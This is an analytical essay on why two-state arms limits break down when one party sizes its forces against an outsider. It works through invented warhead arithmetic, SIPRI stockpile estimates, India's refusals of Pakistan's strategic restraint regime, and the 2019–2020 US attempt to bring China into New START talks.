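# Why two-state arms limits fail when arsenals are sized against a third state, and what this means for a US–China agreement on AI

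## How a third state can set the size of an arsenal

A bilateral arms limit is an agreement between two states to cap some class of weapon, and it binds nobody else. The cap may cover nuclear warheads, the missiles and aircraft that carry them or, in older treaties, warships. One example is New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear forces, and which expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The case for such limits is that each side arms largely because the other does, so if both stop together, they save money and neither is less safe.

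That reasoning has a problem when one of the two states is also arming against a third. A third state, or outsider, is one that the agreement does not bind but whose forces at least one of the parties must take into account. China is an outsider when India and Pakistan discuss restraint, and it has recently become one for the United States and Russia. An agreement between the United States and China to limit the development of artificial intelligence would also have outsiders, because it would not limit any other country's AI programme. This section starts with nuclear arsenals because warheads can be counted, and governments and scholars have argued for decades about how many are enough.

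### How many weapons are enough

Sizing an arsenal means deciding how many weapons a state needs to answer its rivals. For nuclear weapons, the usual test is whether enough would survive a rival's first strike, and reach their targets, to make the rival regret attacking. Planners call this a second-strike capability. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that all nine nuclear-armed states prioritize this capability, and that this is perhaps the most important reason they keep modernizing their arsenals.

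The number of missiles a state needs therefore depends heavily on what its rival can do. The more of them the rival could destroy on the ground, the more the state must build to have the same number left. If the rival's defences would stop half of the missiles that arrive, the state needs twice as many. So a rival can raise a state's requirement without adding any warheads of its own. A state also need not match its rival weapon for weapon, provided that what survives would do enough damage.

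A state with two rivals can often use the same weapons against both, because a warhead held unused to deter one also deters the other. Suppose it needs *a* warheads against the first rival and *b* against the second. If it expects to fight at most one of them at a time, it needs only the larger of *a* and *b*, since enough warheads for the more demanding rival are also enough for the other. If it may have to face both at once, it cannot count the same warhead twice, so it needs *a* + *b*.

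Real requirements often fall somewhere between. A war with one rival might use up part of the arsenal and leave the state exposed to the other. A missile that can reach a nearby rival may also be unable to reach a distant one, so if a state has many short-range missiles, only part of its arsenal can reach both rivals.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers here are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose India needs 200 warheads against China and 120 against Pakistan. Suppose also that Pakistan, whose only nuclear rival is India, feels safe with 80% as many warheads as India has.

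If we first leave China out, India needs 120 warheads and Pakistan needs 0.8 × 120 = 96. If fear of each other has led both to build more than that, they can agree to limits of 120 and 96 and reduce their arsenals without giving up any warheads they need.

When China is added back to the example, India could still deter Pakistan with 120 warheads, but it will refuse any ceiling under 200. If India has 200, Pakistan will want 160. The two could sign a pact at those numbers, though it would not reduce India's arsenal, since India would have kept 200 anyway. The pact might still be worth having, because it would stop both states from going higher and inspections might calm some suspicions. But Pakistan would end up with 64 more warheads than in the case without China. It would have them because of China, a country with which it has no quarrel in this example.

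If India must be ready for China and Pakistan at the same time, it needs 200 + 120 = 320 warheads, and Pakistan's share rises to 256. Even this calculation is favourable to a pact, because it assumes that India's need against Pakistan stays at 120 however many warheads Pakistan builds. If that need grew as Pakistan went from 96 towards 256, India's total would exceed 320 and Pakistan's would rise above 256 in response.

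A limit can hold as long as it exceeds what each party needs against outsiders. The difference is that party's margin. In the example, an India that fights one war at a time needs 200 warheads against outsiders, so a ceiling of 250 leaves it a margin of 50, and a ceiling of 120 leaves it 80 short. Pakistan needs no warheads against outsiders, so it has a margin under any ceiling. The same pact can therefore look harmless to Pakistan and dangerous to India, even if both governments are arguing in good faith.

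### Why deeper cuts bring in more outsiders

Whether a third state affects the size of two states' arsenals depends on how high the two set their ceiling. Two states with very large arsenals can ignore a third with a small one, but they become less able to do so as they reduce their own. The latest estimates from Kristensen and Korda give a rough idea of the gaps in arsenal size.

| State | Military stockpile, January 2025 | Military stockpile, January 2026 | Total inventory, January 2026 |
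|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

A state's stockpile is the number of warheads it could use, some of them only after preparation. The total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. Kristensen and Korda estimate all of these figures from what outsiders can observe of each state's forces and from how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. Most of Russia's apparent increase comes from their reassessment of its shorter-range weapons. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600, some 200 above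 their figure. The uncertainty is likely to grow, because several governments now publish less than they did and New START's data exchanges ended with the treaty.

Santoro (2021), in *US-China Nuclear Relations*, writes that the United States and Russia historically treated China as a "lesser included case". China's arsenal was so much smaller that the forces they built against each other would also be enough against China. Santoro says this is why only Washington and Moscow have had an arms control relationship. Their approach to China is an example of the rule of the more demanding rival.

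Suppose, as a crude assumption, that the United States and Russia each needed as many warheads against a third state as that state has. Under a ceiling of 2,000 apiece, matching China's 620 would leave both plenty of room. Under a ceiling of 600, matching China alone would put both over the limit. Russia would by then also be concerned about Britain and France, which are allies of the United States. They hold 515 warheads between them, and in July 2025 they declared that their nuclear forces "can be coordinated". If Moscow took that to mean it might face both together, it would have to count their arsenals together. Because a third state may threaten one party and be an ally of the other, the parties' room under a ceiling can shrink at quite different rates.

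The margin narrows as a third state's arsenal grows. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but that even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the current stockpile of either Russia or the United States. If Russia and the United States each size their arsenals against the more demanding rival, both have a wide margin at present levels. The margin looks much narrower to those in Washington who argue that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time.

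### The strategic chain

A state outside one pair of rivals usually has rivals of its own, and some of those have others. *The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017) traces these connections through Asia. The report came out of a 15-month Brookings Institution project in which former officials and scholars from Pakistan, India, China and the United States met three times in 2016. The participants spoke for themselves, not for their governments.

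In the strategic chain, Pakistan responds to India, India responds to both Pakistan and China, and China responds to both India and the United States. The thesis is that nobody can understand or manage any of these rivalries by considering only two countries at a time, because each rivalry sustains the next. Pakistan is unlikely to restrain itself unless India does. India will be very reluctant to restrain itself alone, or to accept controls with Pakistan that it believes would limit its ability to respond to China, unless China shows some restraint. China may keep resisting limits as long as the United States accepts none on the capabilities that worry Beijing.

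Most of those capabilities are non-nuclear. Zhao Tong, who wrote the project's paper on China, ranked missile defence and conventional prompt global strike (the ability to hit distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons) highest among them. Both threaten to reduce the number of Chinese warheads that would survive an attack and get through defences. China had long accepted what some of its experts call "uncertain retaliation", where an attacker could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, but it was moving towards a force that could certainly strike back. Besides American weapons, Zhao's reasons for the change included China's growing wealth and its leaders' conviction that the country must never again fall behind in important military technology.

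Participants in the Brookings meetings described how an American improvement in missile defences or conventional strike forces could lead China to counter or copy it, India to react to China, and Pakistan to react to India. Santoro uses the term "security trilemma" for the same sort of effect, in which a step in one two-state relationship upsets another. Some participants concluded that the United States and China might have to show restraint before India and Pakistan could adopt certain kinds of restraint themselves.

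Influence seems much weaker in the other direction. Zhao wrote that China had traditionally paid little attention to the nuclear competition between India and Pakistan, although India's longer-range missiles and missile submarines might change that. If that inattention continues, a pact between India and Pakistan would give Beijing little reason to build less. Pakistan also has nothing obvious to offer that would make Washington rethink its missile defences.

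The chain is also a simplification, as Einhorn and Sidhu acknowledge. They left Russia out to keep the project manageable and to avoid the quarrels between Moscow and Washington, though they concede that it might well have been another link. There are also ties between states that are not next to each other in the chain. China's long-standing military partnership with Pakistan is so close that Indian officials have begun to consider a war on two fronts. In the invented example, this accounts for the step from 200 to 320. Pakistan, in turn, worries about India's growing cooperation with the United States.

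One question in Einhorn and Sidhu's project was how much these links explain the failure to agree on restraint. They also listed other causes: old conflicts, mistrust, domestic pressures, different ideas of the national interest, and resentment of foreign interference. The project's meetings produced plausible accounts of how the links work, but did not separate their effect from that of the other causes.

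There is decent evidence that India sizes its forces with China in mind. Its spending on long-range missiles is better evidence than its statements, because any government can name a distant threat to justify weapons it wants for other reasons. In 2017 India still had no missile that could reach all of China from southern India. Kristensen and Korda find that over the past decade it has put more resources into longer-range weapons that appear to be meant for China, though the rivalry with Pakistan still weighs heavily in its planning. This does not reassure Pakistanis. Syed Muhammad Ali, who wrote the project's paper on Pakistan, argued that India could use its most advanced missiles more effectively against Pakistan than against China. Pakistan cannot discount the warheads that India says are for China, because India could aim them at Pakistan instead.

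Other evidence suggests that removing China would not be enough. Ali described Pakistan's nuclear weapons as an affordable answer to an India that spends almost seven times as much on its military. Pakistan is therefore responding to India's army as well as its warheads, and the example's figure of 0.8 leaves the army out. India also doesn't match its rivals in the way a simple model would predict. Rajesh Rajagopalan observed in his paper on India that it had not responded to the pace at which Pakistan was building warheads, partly because it wants nuclear weapons only for retaliation. That may also explain why India accepts having less than a third as many warheads as China.

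This suggests at most that China would probably keep India from accepting a deep limit even if India trusted Pakistan completely. It does not show that India and Pakistan would sign one if China did not exist, and the dispute over Kashmir alone is reason to doubt that they would. None of the proposals the Brookings group agreed on includes a ceiling on warheads, and for India and Pakistan the group only asked the two governments to consider measures of restraint "where feasible".

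## Pakistan's offer of a strategic restraint regime and India's refusal

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own later that month. In October, Pakistan offered India a set of mutual limits that it called a strategic restraint regime. India refused, and has refused each time Pakistan has repeated the offer. The usual explanation is that the regime would have restricted India's arsenal but not China's. Much of the evidence supports this, but India also had other reasons to refuse, and some of the proposed limits would not have weakened it against China.

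### The three parts of the offer

*Strategic Restraint Regime in South Asia* (Khan, Khan and Hyder, 2018) lists the regime's parts as nuclear restraint, a conventional balance and the resolution of all disputes between the two countries. Pakistani officials call these parts interlocking, which in practice has meant that India could not accept only the part it liked.

*Trilateral Strategic Confidence Building Measures in Southern Asia* (2022), by the retired Pakistani brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan, gives the fullest description of the proposal. In his account, the nuclear part would require both countries to limit the range and payload of their missiles and keep warheads separate from missiles. Neither would build or buy submarine-launched ballistic missiles, or develop or deploy missile defences. Neither country had deployed its nuclear weapons in 1998, so the rule on warheads would only have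 formalised existing practice.

These terms applied equally to both countries but would have restricted India more. Pakistan needs missiles that can cross India, while India would need a much longer range to reach Beijing. India was also planning submarine-launched missiles. Khan mentions no limit on the number of warheads, so the dispute has mostly been about which kinds of weapon each country may have.

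The conventional part would have created zones along the border in which each side kept few forces. The two armies would also have told each other which of their units were meant for attack. Dawn (2020), a Pakistani newspaper, instead describes this part as a proportionate reduction in the two countries' armed forces. The difference matters to India because it could send troops withdrawn from the Pakistani border to its border with China, but disbanding them would leave it with fewer for either.

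Pakistan wanted talks on the two countries' disputes to continue without interruption until they reached a settlement. The main dispute is over Kashmir, a Muslim-majority territory that both countries claim. Each has controlled part of it since their first war. India's parliament had passed a resolution claiming all of it, so even agreeing to negotiate its status would have been a large concession for India.

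### Refusals and repeat offers since 1998

The two countries' foreign secretaries met in Islamabad from 16 to 18 October 1998. According to *A Tiny Step Forward* (1998), a commentary in the Indian magazine *Outlook*, India proposed that both countries promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It also proposed extending their existing promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations to cover cities and economic targets. Pakistan rejected both ideas and proposed restraint arrangements and a pact against war. India rejected the pact because Pakistan had linked it to Kashmir.

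Each government offered the commitments that would restrict it least. India had the stronger army, so it gave up little by promising not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan relied on the threat of nuclear use to make up for its weaker army. Pakistan could easily accept limits on missile range and submarine-launched missiles because it had only India to deter.

India was also negotiating with the United States, which had imposed sanctions over the tests. In Rome that November, Indian officials told the Americans that they were all for strategic restraint someday, as a "futuristic measure". The phrase comes from *Memorandum to General Ralston, VCJCS, from Strobe Talbott* (27 November 1998, since declassified), which Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, wrote to Joseph Ralston, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

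The Indians in Rome were responding to American demands, not to Pakistan's offer. Those demands included a halt to the production of fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in warheads) and restraint in developing and deploying missiles. Talbott hoped that India would stop at the two types of land-based missile it was already developing, give up sea-launched ones, limit the number of missiles it built, and keep missiles, launchers and warheads apart. This was close to the nuclear part of Pakistan's offer, without the parts on Kashmir and conventional forces. India still refused, which suggests that it would have resisted the nuclear limits even if Pakistan had offered them alone.

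Talbott thought the Indians wanted to keep all their military options open while they wore down the sanctions. He also blamed politics in New Delhi, where Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government was weak and divided. Jaswant Singh, who led the Indian side, told him privately he hoped to get some voluntary limits into a review of defence policy. So at least one senior Indian thought the country could safely accept some restraint, or wanted Talbott to believe he thought so.

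In February 1999 Indian Prime Minister Vajpayee visited Pakistan, and the two governments signed the Lahore Declaration and a memorandum on reducing nuclear risks. A few months later they fought a short war at Kargil, in Kashmir.

The next opportunity came in February 2004, when the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on nuclear confidence-building, meaning steps that reduce suspicion and the risk of accidents without necessarily limiting weapons. Dawn reported at the time that a restraint regime was among the suggestions, and that Pakistan's foreign ministry spokesman did not think India would reject it out of hand. The talks led to agreements to give notice of missile tests, in 2005, and to report nuclear accidents, in 2007, but not to a restraint regime.

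India rejected the regime outright on 27 December 2011, according to The News' *India rejects Pak proposals on nuclear restraint* (2011), a Pakistani account that relies on Pakistani officials. India wanted to build on the Lahore memorandum instead. It also proposed an exchange of military bands, which the Pakistanis took as a sign that India was not serious. One Pakistani official conceded that Pakistan had not presented the details, and said it would do so once India was ready to discuss nuclear restraint. India therefore rejected the idea of the regime before seeing its detailed terms.

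Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, called for the regime again in February 2016. In October 2020 Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the offer was still open, with the same three parts.

Relations have since become much worse. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. By July 2026 the only channel left between the two governments was a weekly call between their directors of military operations, according to The Jakarta Post's *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?* (2026).

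The latest dispute is about submarines. SIPRI estimated in 2026 that India had put about 12 warheads aboard a submarine on patrol, after decades of storing its warheads separately. Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to the National Command Authority, responded that Pakistan might review how it deploys its own weapons, according to Indian Defence News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026). Sarfraz Sattar, who like Kidwai once headed the organisation that manages Pakistan's arsenal, warned that the lack of any arms control framework between the two countries made misunderstandings more dangerous. Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture* (2026) reported that another adviser, Mazhar Jamil, called for dialogue and a way of managing crises but dismissed India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first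 as a "diplomatic ruse".

### India's argument from China

Vajpayee gave China as a reason for the tests in a letter to President Clinton on 11 May 1998, the day India's tests began. He did not name China, but described a nuclear-armed state on India's border that had attacked India in 1962. He said relations had improved over the previous decade but distrust remained, mainly because of the unsettled border. He added that the same country had helped another of India's neighbours, meaning Pakistan, with nuclear weapons.

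His government had been saying such things before the tests. In April the defence minister, George Fernandes, had warned of a threat from China (Carnegie Endowment, 2000). Washington leaked the letter, which annoyed New Delhi and, according to Outlook's *Rogue Letter*, set off a heated exchange between India and China. UNIDIR's *The Implications of South Asia's Nuclear Tests* (2023), the record of a September 1998 conference, notes that China's first response to the tests was moderate and hardened only after Indian leaders cited a Chinese threat to justify them.

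The letter is limited evidence about the restraint regime, though. Vajpayee wrote it five months before Pakistan made its offer. He was also trying to win the sympathy of the US government, which was about to decide on sanctions and might accept China as an explanation.

The Indian government published the main points of its nuclear doctrine in January 2003. They call for a "credible minimum" deterrent, but set no fixed size for it and allow it to change with the threat. Khan reads the doctrine as letting the minimum grow in response to anything China or Pakistan adds to its forces. India could hardly promise Pakistan a fixed limit while reserving the right to respond to China. Pakistan also says it keeps a credible minimum without a ceiling, but it responds only to India.

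Rajesh Rajagopalan writes in his paper for Einhorn and Sidhu that India originally built nuclear weapons in response to Pakistan's programme in the 1980s, but paid much more attention to China after 1998. Indians generally see Pakistan as the more pressing threat and China as the greater one in the long run. Rajagopalan cites a remark by India's defence secretary that the armed forces must be able to dominate one country in a war and deter another, and he has little doubt that the secretary meant Pakistan and China.

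To deter China, India needs weapons that it could do without if Pakistan were its only rival. They must have a long range, and some must be able to survive a Chinese first strike, which is the main reason to put missiles on submarines. In 2017 India had one missile submarine, whose missiles could not reach China from the Bay of Bengal, and Rajagopalan expected work on such weapons to continue for at least two more decades. Pakistan's terms would have stopped this work early. A ban on submarine missiles would have ended the submarine part of India's deterrent, and a range limit set with Pakistan in mind would have left India unable to threaten Chinese cities.

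India has been free to build quickly, but Rajagopalan estimated that its arsenal grew by only three or four warheads a year. It might therefore have been able to accept a high ceiling on warheads if Pakistan had proposed one. However, it could not have limited the range of its missiles or given up the option of deploying nuclear weapons at sea without weakening itself against China.

### Why India could not make a deal with China first

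If India's problem is China, the obvious remedy is a limit that binds China, but Beijing has shown no interest in one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, including China. Robert Wirsing recounts that in June 1998 China joined the other four in condemning the Indian and Pakistani tests and calling on both countries to stop. Negotiating nuclear limits with India would mean treating India as a nuclear-weapon state, a status China says it does not have.

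Khan writes that China does not want to discuss nuclear issues with either India or Pakistan and gives little weight to India's claim to be its strategic equal. China builds its arsenal mainly with the United States in mind, so it would gain little from a promise of Indian restraint, and making the same promise could weaken it against the United States.

China has been willing to discuss conventional forces. In agreements signed in 1993 and 1996, China and India promised to keep their forces along the disputed border to a minimum. They also agreed to avoid exercises there by more than one division, about 15,000 troops, and to keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres away. Pakistan was the third state in this case, but India still accepted the limits, which applied only near the border with China and left it free to use the same troops and aircraft elsewhere. The agreements did not prevent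 a standoff in 2017 or deadly fighting in 2020, but no third state caused those failures.

### What India accepted and what it refused

If China was India's main reason for refusing, India should have accepted measures that affected only its position against Pakistan and refused those that would also have weakened it against China. Its record looks like this:

| Measure | India's response | Likely effect on India's position against China |
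|---|---|---|
| No attacks on each other's nuclear installations (1988) | Accepted | None |
| Notice of military exercises, and rules on airspace (1991) | Accepted | None |
| Lahore memorandum: talks on doctrine, warning of accidents, a pause in nuclear tests (1999) | Accepted | Small, because either side could resume testing if its supreme interests were at stake |
| Notice of ballistic missile tests (2005) | Accepted | None, because India could still test any missile |
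| Limits on missile range | Refused | Large, if the limit kept Chinese cities out of reach |
| No submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Refused | Large |
| No missile defences | Refused | No defence against Chinese missiles either |
| A nuclear test ban between the two countries | Refused | No tests of warheads meant for China |
| Warheads kept apart from missiles | Refused as part of the regime | Small in 1998, larger once India had missile submarines |
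| Proportionate cuts in armed forces | Refused as part of the regime | Fewer troops for the Chinese border |
| Zones with few forces along the Pakistani border | Refused as part of the regime | None, and possibly more troops for the Chinese border |
| A pact against war, linked to Kashmir | Refused | None |

The agreements India accepted fit the prediction. In 1988, for example, Prime Ministers Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed the agreement on nuclear installations, under which each country gives the other a yearly list of sites that the other must not attack. This agreement takes no weapons away from India, and the later ones mostly require it to share information. But a state with no interest in any arms limits would have accepted the same measures, so these agreements alone cannot show that China was the reason.

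The refusals are more informative. India's rejection of limits on submarine-launched missiles, missile range, missile defence and testing fits well with the explanation that it was arming against China. Its refusal to keep warheads apart from missiles fits less obviously, because India already stored them separately in 1998 and the rule would have changed little at the time. But a submarine on patrol cannot return to port for its warheads after an attack, so accepting the rule would have meant giving up any useful deterrent at sea.

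India's concern about China does not explain why it refused a pact against war, or zones along the Pakistani border like those it had agreed to discuss with China. Nor does it explain India's conduct over missile tests, since advance notice to Pakistan would not have weakened India against China. Tariq Osman Hyder, who led Pakistan's delegation in the talks on confidence-building from 2004 to 2007, complained in *Strategic Restraint in South Asia*, a paper he gave in Islamabad in 2013, that India had recently tested two submarine missiles without notifying Pakistan. India replied after a long delay that the missiles were not ballistic, although its own defence research organisation had said they were. In 2026 Jamil was still complaining about unannounced submarine missile tests.

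### India's other reasons

India's advantage in conventional forces explains some of these refusals. Khan says India does not want limits on its army because it is stronger than Pakistan but not stronger than China. His argument therefore involves India's wish to keep its lead over Pakistan as well as its concern about China. Rajagopalan thinks this lead is small. Some assessments he cites conclude that it is too small for an effective offensive in response to a terrorist attack, so India may have felt it could not give up any of it.

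The zones would also have conflicted with how the Indian army wanted to be able to attack Pakistan. After militants attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, the army proposed a plan that became known as Cold Start. Units already near the border would make quick, shallow attacks along a broad front before Pakistan could mobilise and before other governments could intervene. Keeping forces away from the border would have made that much harder. The Indian government later disavowed the plan. Because the plan came after 1998, it cannot explain the first refusal, but it helps explain the refusals of the following decade.

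Kashmir was a separate obstacle that would have remained even without China. Pakistan has argued that arms agreements will not last while the dispute continues. Maleeha Lodhi, a Pakistani diplomat quoted by Khan and colleagues, warned that confidence-building can become a substitute for solving the underlying problem. To India, linking arms restraint to Kashmir looked like an attempt to reopen a question it considered closed, in return for restraint it did not want.

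Pride and status also come up repeatedly. The News attributed the 2011 rejection to New Delhi's view of itself as a global player that did not want to be linked with Pakistan on matters such as missile defence or a nuclear test ban. It did not mention China. This was the view of frustrated Pakistani officials after a bad meeting, but it agrees with what the Americans had found in 1998. Talbott reported then that India resisted outside involvement in South Asian security except on terms "so broad and global as to be meaningless" (*Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India*, The Diplomat, 2024).

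India had long asked for global disarmament on equal terms. In a 1998 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the Indian government objected that the NPT perpetuated five countries' possession of nuclear weapons. That September, Vajpayee told a New York audience that the tests had been a matter of national security and a challenge to "nuclear apartheid", as Rediff's *Vajpayee blasts P-5 for enforcing nuclear hegemony* reported.

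These objections are hard to separate from the one about China. A government that wants to be seen as China's equal will dislike a regime that pairs it with Pakistan, and global disarmament would bind China too. The treaty banning all nuclear tests helps to separate them, though only partly, because India refused to sign it even though China signed it in 1996. India's defenders can answer that China had by then carried out dozens of tests, and that a ban would have preserved its lead. That answer is reasonable, but it means that India wanted not only China's signature but also terms that would let India catch up.

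Concern about China was probably enough to make India refuse the strictest nuclear limits in Pakistan's offer. In talks with the United States, India refused similar limits that were not tied to terms on Kashmir and the army. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, since India was also resisting sanctions and demanding recognition as a nuclear power. Pakistan made its nuclear limits conditional on terms covering Kashmir and the army, which India would have resisted for reasons that had little to do with China.

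### Pakistan's reply

Pakistanis do not deny that India cites China, but Hyder calls this an excuse, since most of India's forces face Pakistan. He also accuses Western governments of inconsistency, saying that they tell Pakistan to deal with India alone on Kashmir, but cite China to excuse India from accepting limits when Pakistan proposes them between the two countries.

In his paper for Einhorn and Sidhu, Syed Muhammad Ali cites an assessment that India had spent more than $185 billion on weapons and military infrastructure in twelve years, most of it for use against Pakistan. He adds that India's tanks and artillery suit the terrain and climate of the Pakistani border better than those of the Chinese border. Khan notes that most of the Indian air force's activity and bases are in the west, although India calls China its principal threat.

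The Pakistanis have a good case on conventional forces, but India also keeps about a dozen light mountain divisions for the Chinese border, according to Rajagopalan, and in 2017 it was raising a new corps there that could attack into the mountains. More importantly, where India places its tanks is weak evidence of why it builds long-range missiles. Its army can mainly face Pakistan while its nuclear force increasingly faces China, and the defence secretary's remark about dominating one country and deterring another suggests this division.

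Dawn's *Strategic sanity*, a 2026 opinion article, makes the newer argument that India has put warheads to sea even though its relations with China have improved greatly since their leaders met in Kazan in 2024. The two countries have agreed on border patrols, and trade has grown. The article gives Islamabad's view that India invokes China to please Western governments. But relations can collapse much faster than India can build a missile submarine. In January 2020 India and China agreed to set up a military hotline, and by that summer their soldiers were killing each other in the Himalayas. A cautious Indian planner would not cancel a submarine because relations had been good for two years.

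Jamil offered a different explanation in June 2026, claiming that India's intercontinental missiles were meant to make it a global nuclear power that could threaten Western capitals, according to ETV Bharat's *India's Missile Development Reflects Ambitions Extending Beyond South Asia* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that India's forces are really for use against Pakistan. If he is right, even a treaty that bound China might not persuade India to limit the range of its missiles.

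India and Pakistan could have avoided the problem of China by limiting only missiles too short in range to reach any important Chinese target. India would have given up nothing it needed against China, and its response would have shown how much of its reluctance was about China. Pakistan would have gained less than it wanted, however, because India could still have used its longer-range missiles against Pakistani cities.

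### Bringing China in

Khan accepts that the regime he describes cannot work between two countries now that India fears China and Pakistan will act together. He proposes a new regime that includes all three. It would keep the limits on conventional forces and nuclear weapons, and add economic cooperation and a hotline between the countries' leaders. Disputes over India's borders with China and Pakistan would go to separate talks.

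Khan would start with conventional forces. India already has overlapping agreements with Pakistan and China on exercises, communication between commanders and restrictions near the border, and he wants to combine these into a formal treaty. He would also bring China into the 1988 promise between India and Pakistan not to attack nuclear installations, and widen it to protect the systems leaders use to control their nuclear weapons. The three navies would agree on rules for avoiding incidents at sea, and each country would tell the others about its missile tests.

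Some of this looks achievable. The former officials and scholars in the Brookings project also recommended extending the promise on nuclear installations to the United States as well as China, and studying wider notice of missile tests. These measures resemble those India and Pakistan have already accepted. They might prevent an accident or a misunderstanding, but they would not shrink anyone's arsenal.

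Khan's stricter nuclear proposals face more resistance. He suggests a zone across southern Asia, including Tibet and Xinjiang, in which all three countries would keep their nuclear weapons at low readiness. When he wrote, he could describe this as formalising their existing practice. If India now has warheads aboard a submarine on patrol, it would have to remove them or win an exception for weapons at sea. Kidwai's warning suggests that Pakistan may be moving away from low readiness too.

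Khan also wants the three countries to promise not to deploy missile defences or missiles with several warheads. China has already put several warheads on some of its silo-based missiles, partly to get through American defences. One of Khan's principles is that the three should leave threats from other states out of their discussions. China could not safely leave out the American threat, because the United States would be outside the agreement and free to improve its defences. Beijing would have the same objection to Khan's regime that New Delhi has had to Pakistan's.

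## Washington's attempt to bring China into nuclear talks with Moscow

Khan's three-way regime remains a proposal, but the United States tried something similar in 2019 and 2020, when it asked China to join its nuclear arms control talks with Russia. Unlike India and Pakistan, the United States and Russia already had a treaty limiting their arsenals, and both were complying with its caps. The Trump administration argued that the treaty was no longer enough because it left China out. China refused to join the talks and was still refusing in late 2026, after the treaty had expired.

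### What New START limited

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S.-Russia Talks to Begin Soon, U.S. Says*). Strategic weapons are long-range weapons that the two countries could use against each other's territory. A missile warhead counted as deployed if it was on a missile ready for use. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

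The treaty left out warheads in storage and shorter-range weapons, of which Russia had an estimated 2,000, so each country could own about 6,000 warheads, including retired ones, and still be under the limit of 1,550. But estimates of China's arsenal usually cover all its warheads, so comparing them with 1,550 exaggerates China's relative strength.

Inspectors from each side could visit the other's bases at short notice. General John Hyten, who had commanded US nuclear forces, said in January 2020 that the treaty gave their commander insight into Russia's forces and helped him work out what he needed "to deter the adversary, Russia in this case". He was describing an arsenal sized against one rival.

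The treaty would expire in February 2021 unless the two presidents agreed to extend it by up to five years. In December 2019, Russia offered to extend it without conditions. The Trump administration held back because it wanted a broader agreement that covered Russia's shorter-range weapons, required stricter inspections and included China. Marshall Billingslea, who became the administration's arms control envoy in the spring of 2020, called China's absence "one main failing" of the treaty, as Reif and Bugos reported in *U.S., Russia to Meet on Arms Control* (2020).

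The objection was mostly about China's future arsenal. China had roughly 300 warheads in all, far below the limit of 1,550. But Trump said in March 2020 that China meant to at least double its stockpile over the next decade, and Billingslea later claimed that it wanted some form of parity with the United States and Russia. They feared that China, which had made no commitments, would build as much as it liked and catch up while the other two stayed at 1,550. In October Billingslea dismissed "binary Cold War era arms control approaches" and said that any treaty that ignored China's expansion would be incomplete and ineffective, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020).

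### The invitations of 2019 and 2020

Trump began calling for a three-way agreement in the spring of 2019. That December he said Beijing was "extremely excited" about it, and the State Department separately invited China to two-way talks on strategic security. In February 2020 Trump's national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, became the first administration official to admit publicly that the Chinese were not interested. Trump still promised a "bold new trilateral arms control initiative" on 5 March (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Trump Still Wants Multilateral Arms Control*). The White House had struggled for months to find anyone willing to lead the talks before choosing Billingslea, a Treasury official who had once advised a senator known for opposing arms control treaties.

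To get China to join the talks, Billingslea said that it should behave like a great power if it wanted to be one, and that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion" in an arms race. Andrea Thompson, who had previously held the State Department's top arms control job, thought this would not work. She said China had so many fewer weapons that it had no incentive to negotiate.

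He also expected Russia to help bring China in, but Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov had already said in February that Moscow would not try to persuade Beijing. Lavrov said that if the Americans thought New START was pointless without China, they could deal with that on their own. Russia added that if China joined, Britain and France should too. Billingslea replied that China's build-up was a much greater threat than the British and French arsenals. That was true for the United States, but Russia faced two American allies that together had more warheads than China. Each government therefore wanted to bring in only the outside powers that worried it.

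On 8 June Billingslea invited China to talks in Vienna, and Beijing declined the next day. When the Americans and Russians met there on 22 June, he posted a photograph of the table with Chinese flags in front of empty seats and called China a "no-show". Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, called the scene odd and wished him luck in extending New START. Another Chinese spokesman pointed out that the Americans had got the flag's design wrong, according to *No Progress Toward Extending New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020). The Russian ambassador to Austria then said that the photograph was staged and that no Chinese flags were in the room during the talks, as RFE/RL's *The Art Of The Trilateral Deal?* reported.

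At the meeting, the two delegations agreed to set up technical working groups, and the Americans gave the Russians a classified briefing on China's nuclear forces, according to The Washington Times (2020). The Americans presumably hoped that Moscow would start to worry about China as well. The briefing did not change Russia's public position.

On 8 July Fu told reporters that if the United States was ready to come down to China's level, China would "be happy to participate the next day". He added that everyone knew this would not happen (Associated Press, 2020). In response, the State Department welcomed "China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations" and promised another invitation. Fu had made no such commitment, but had made an offer he expected Washington to refuse, to show why China would not accept Washington's invitation.

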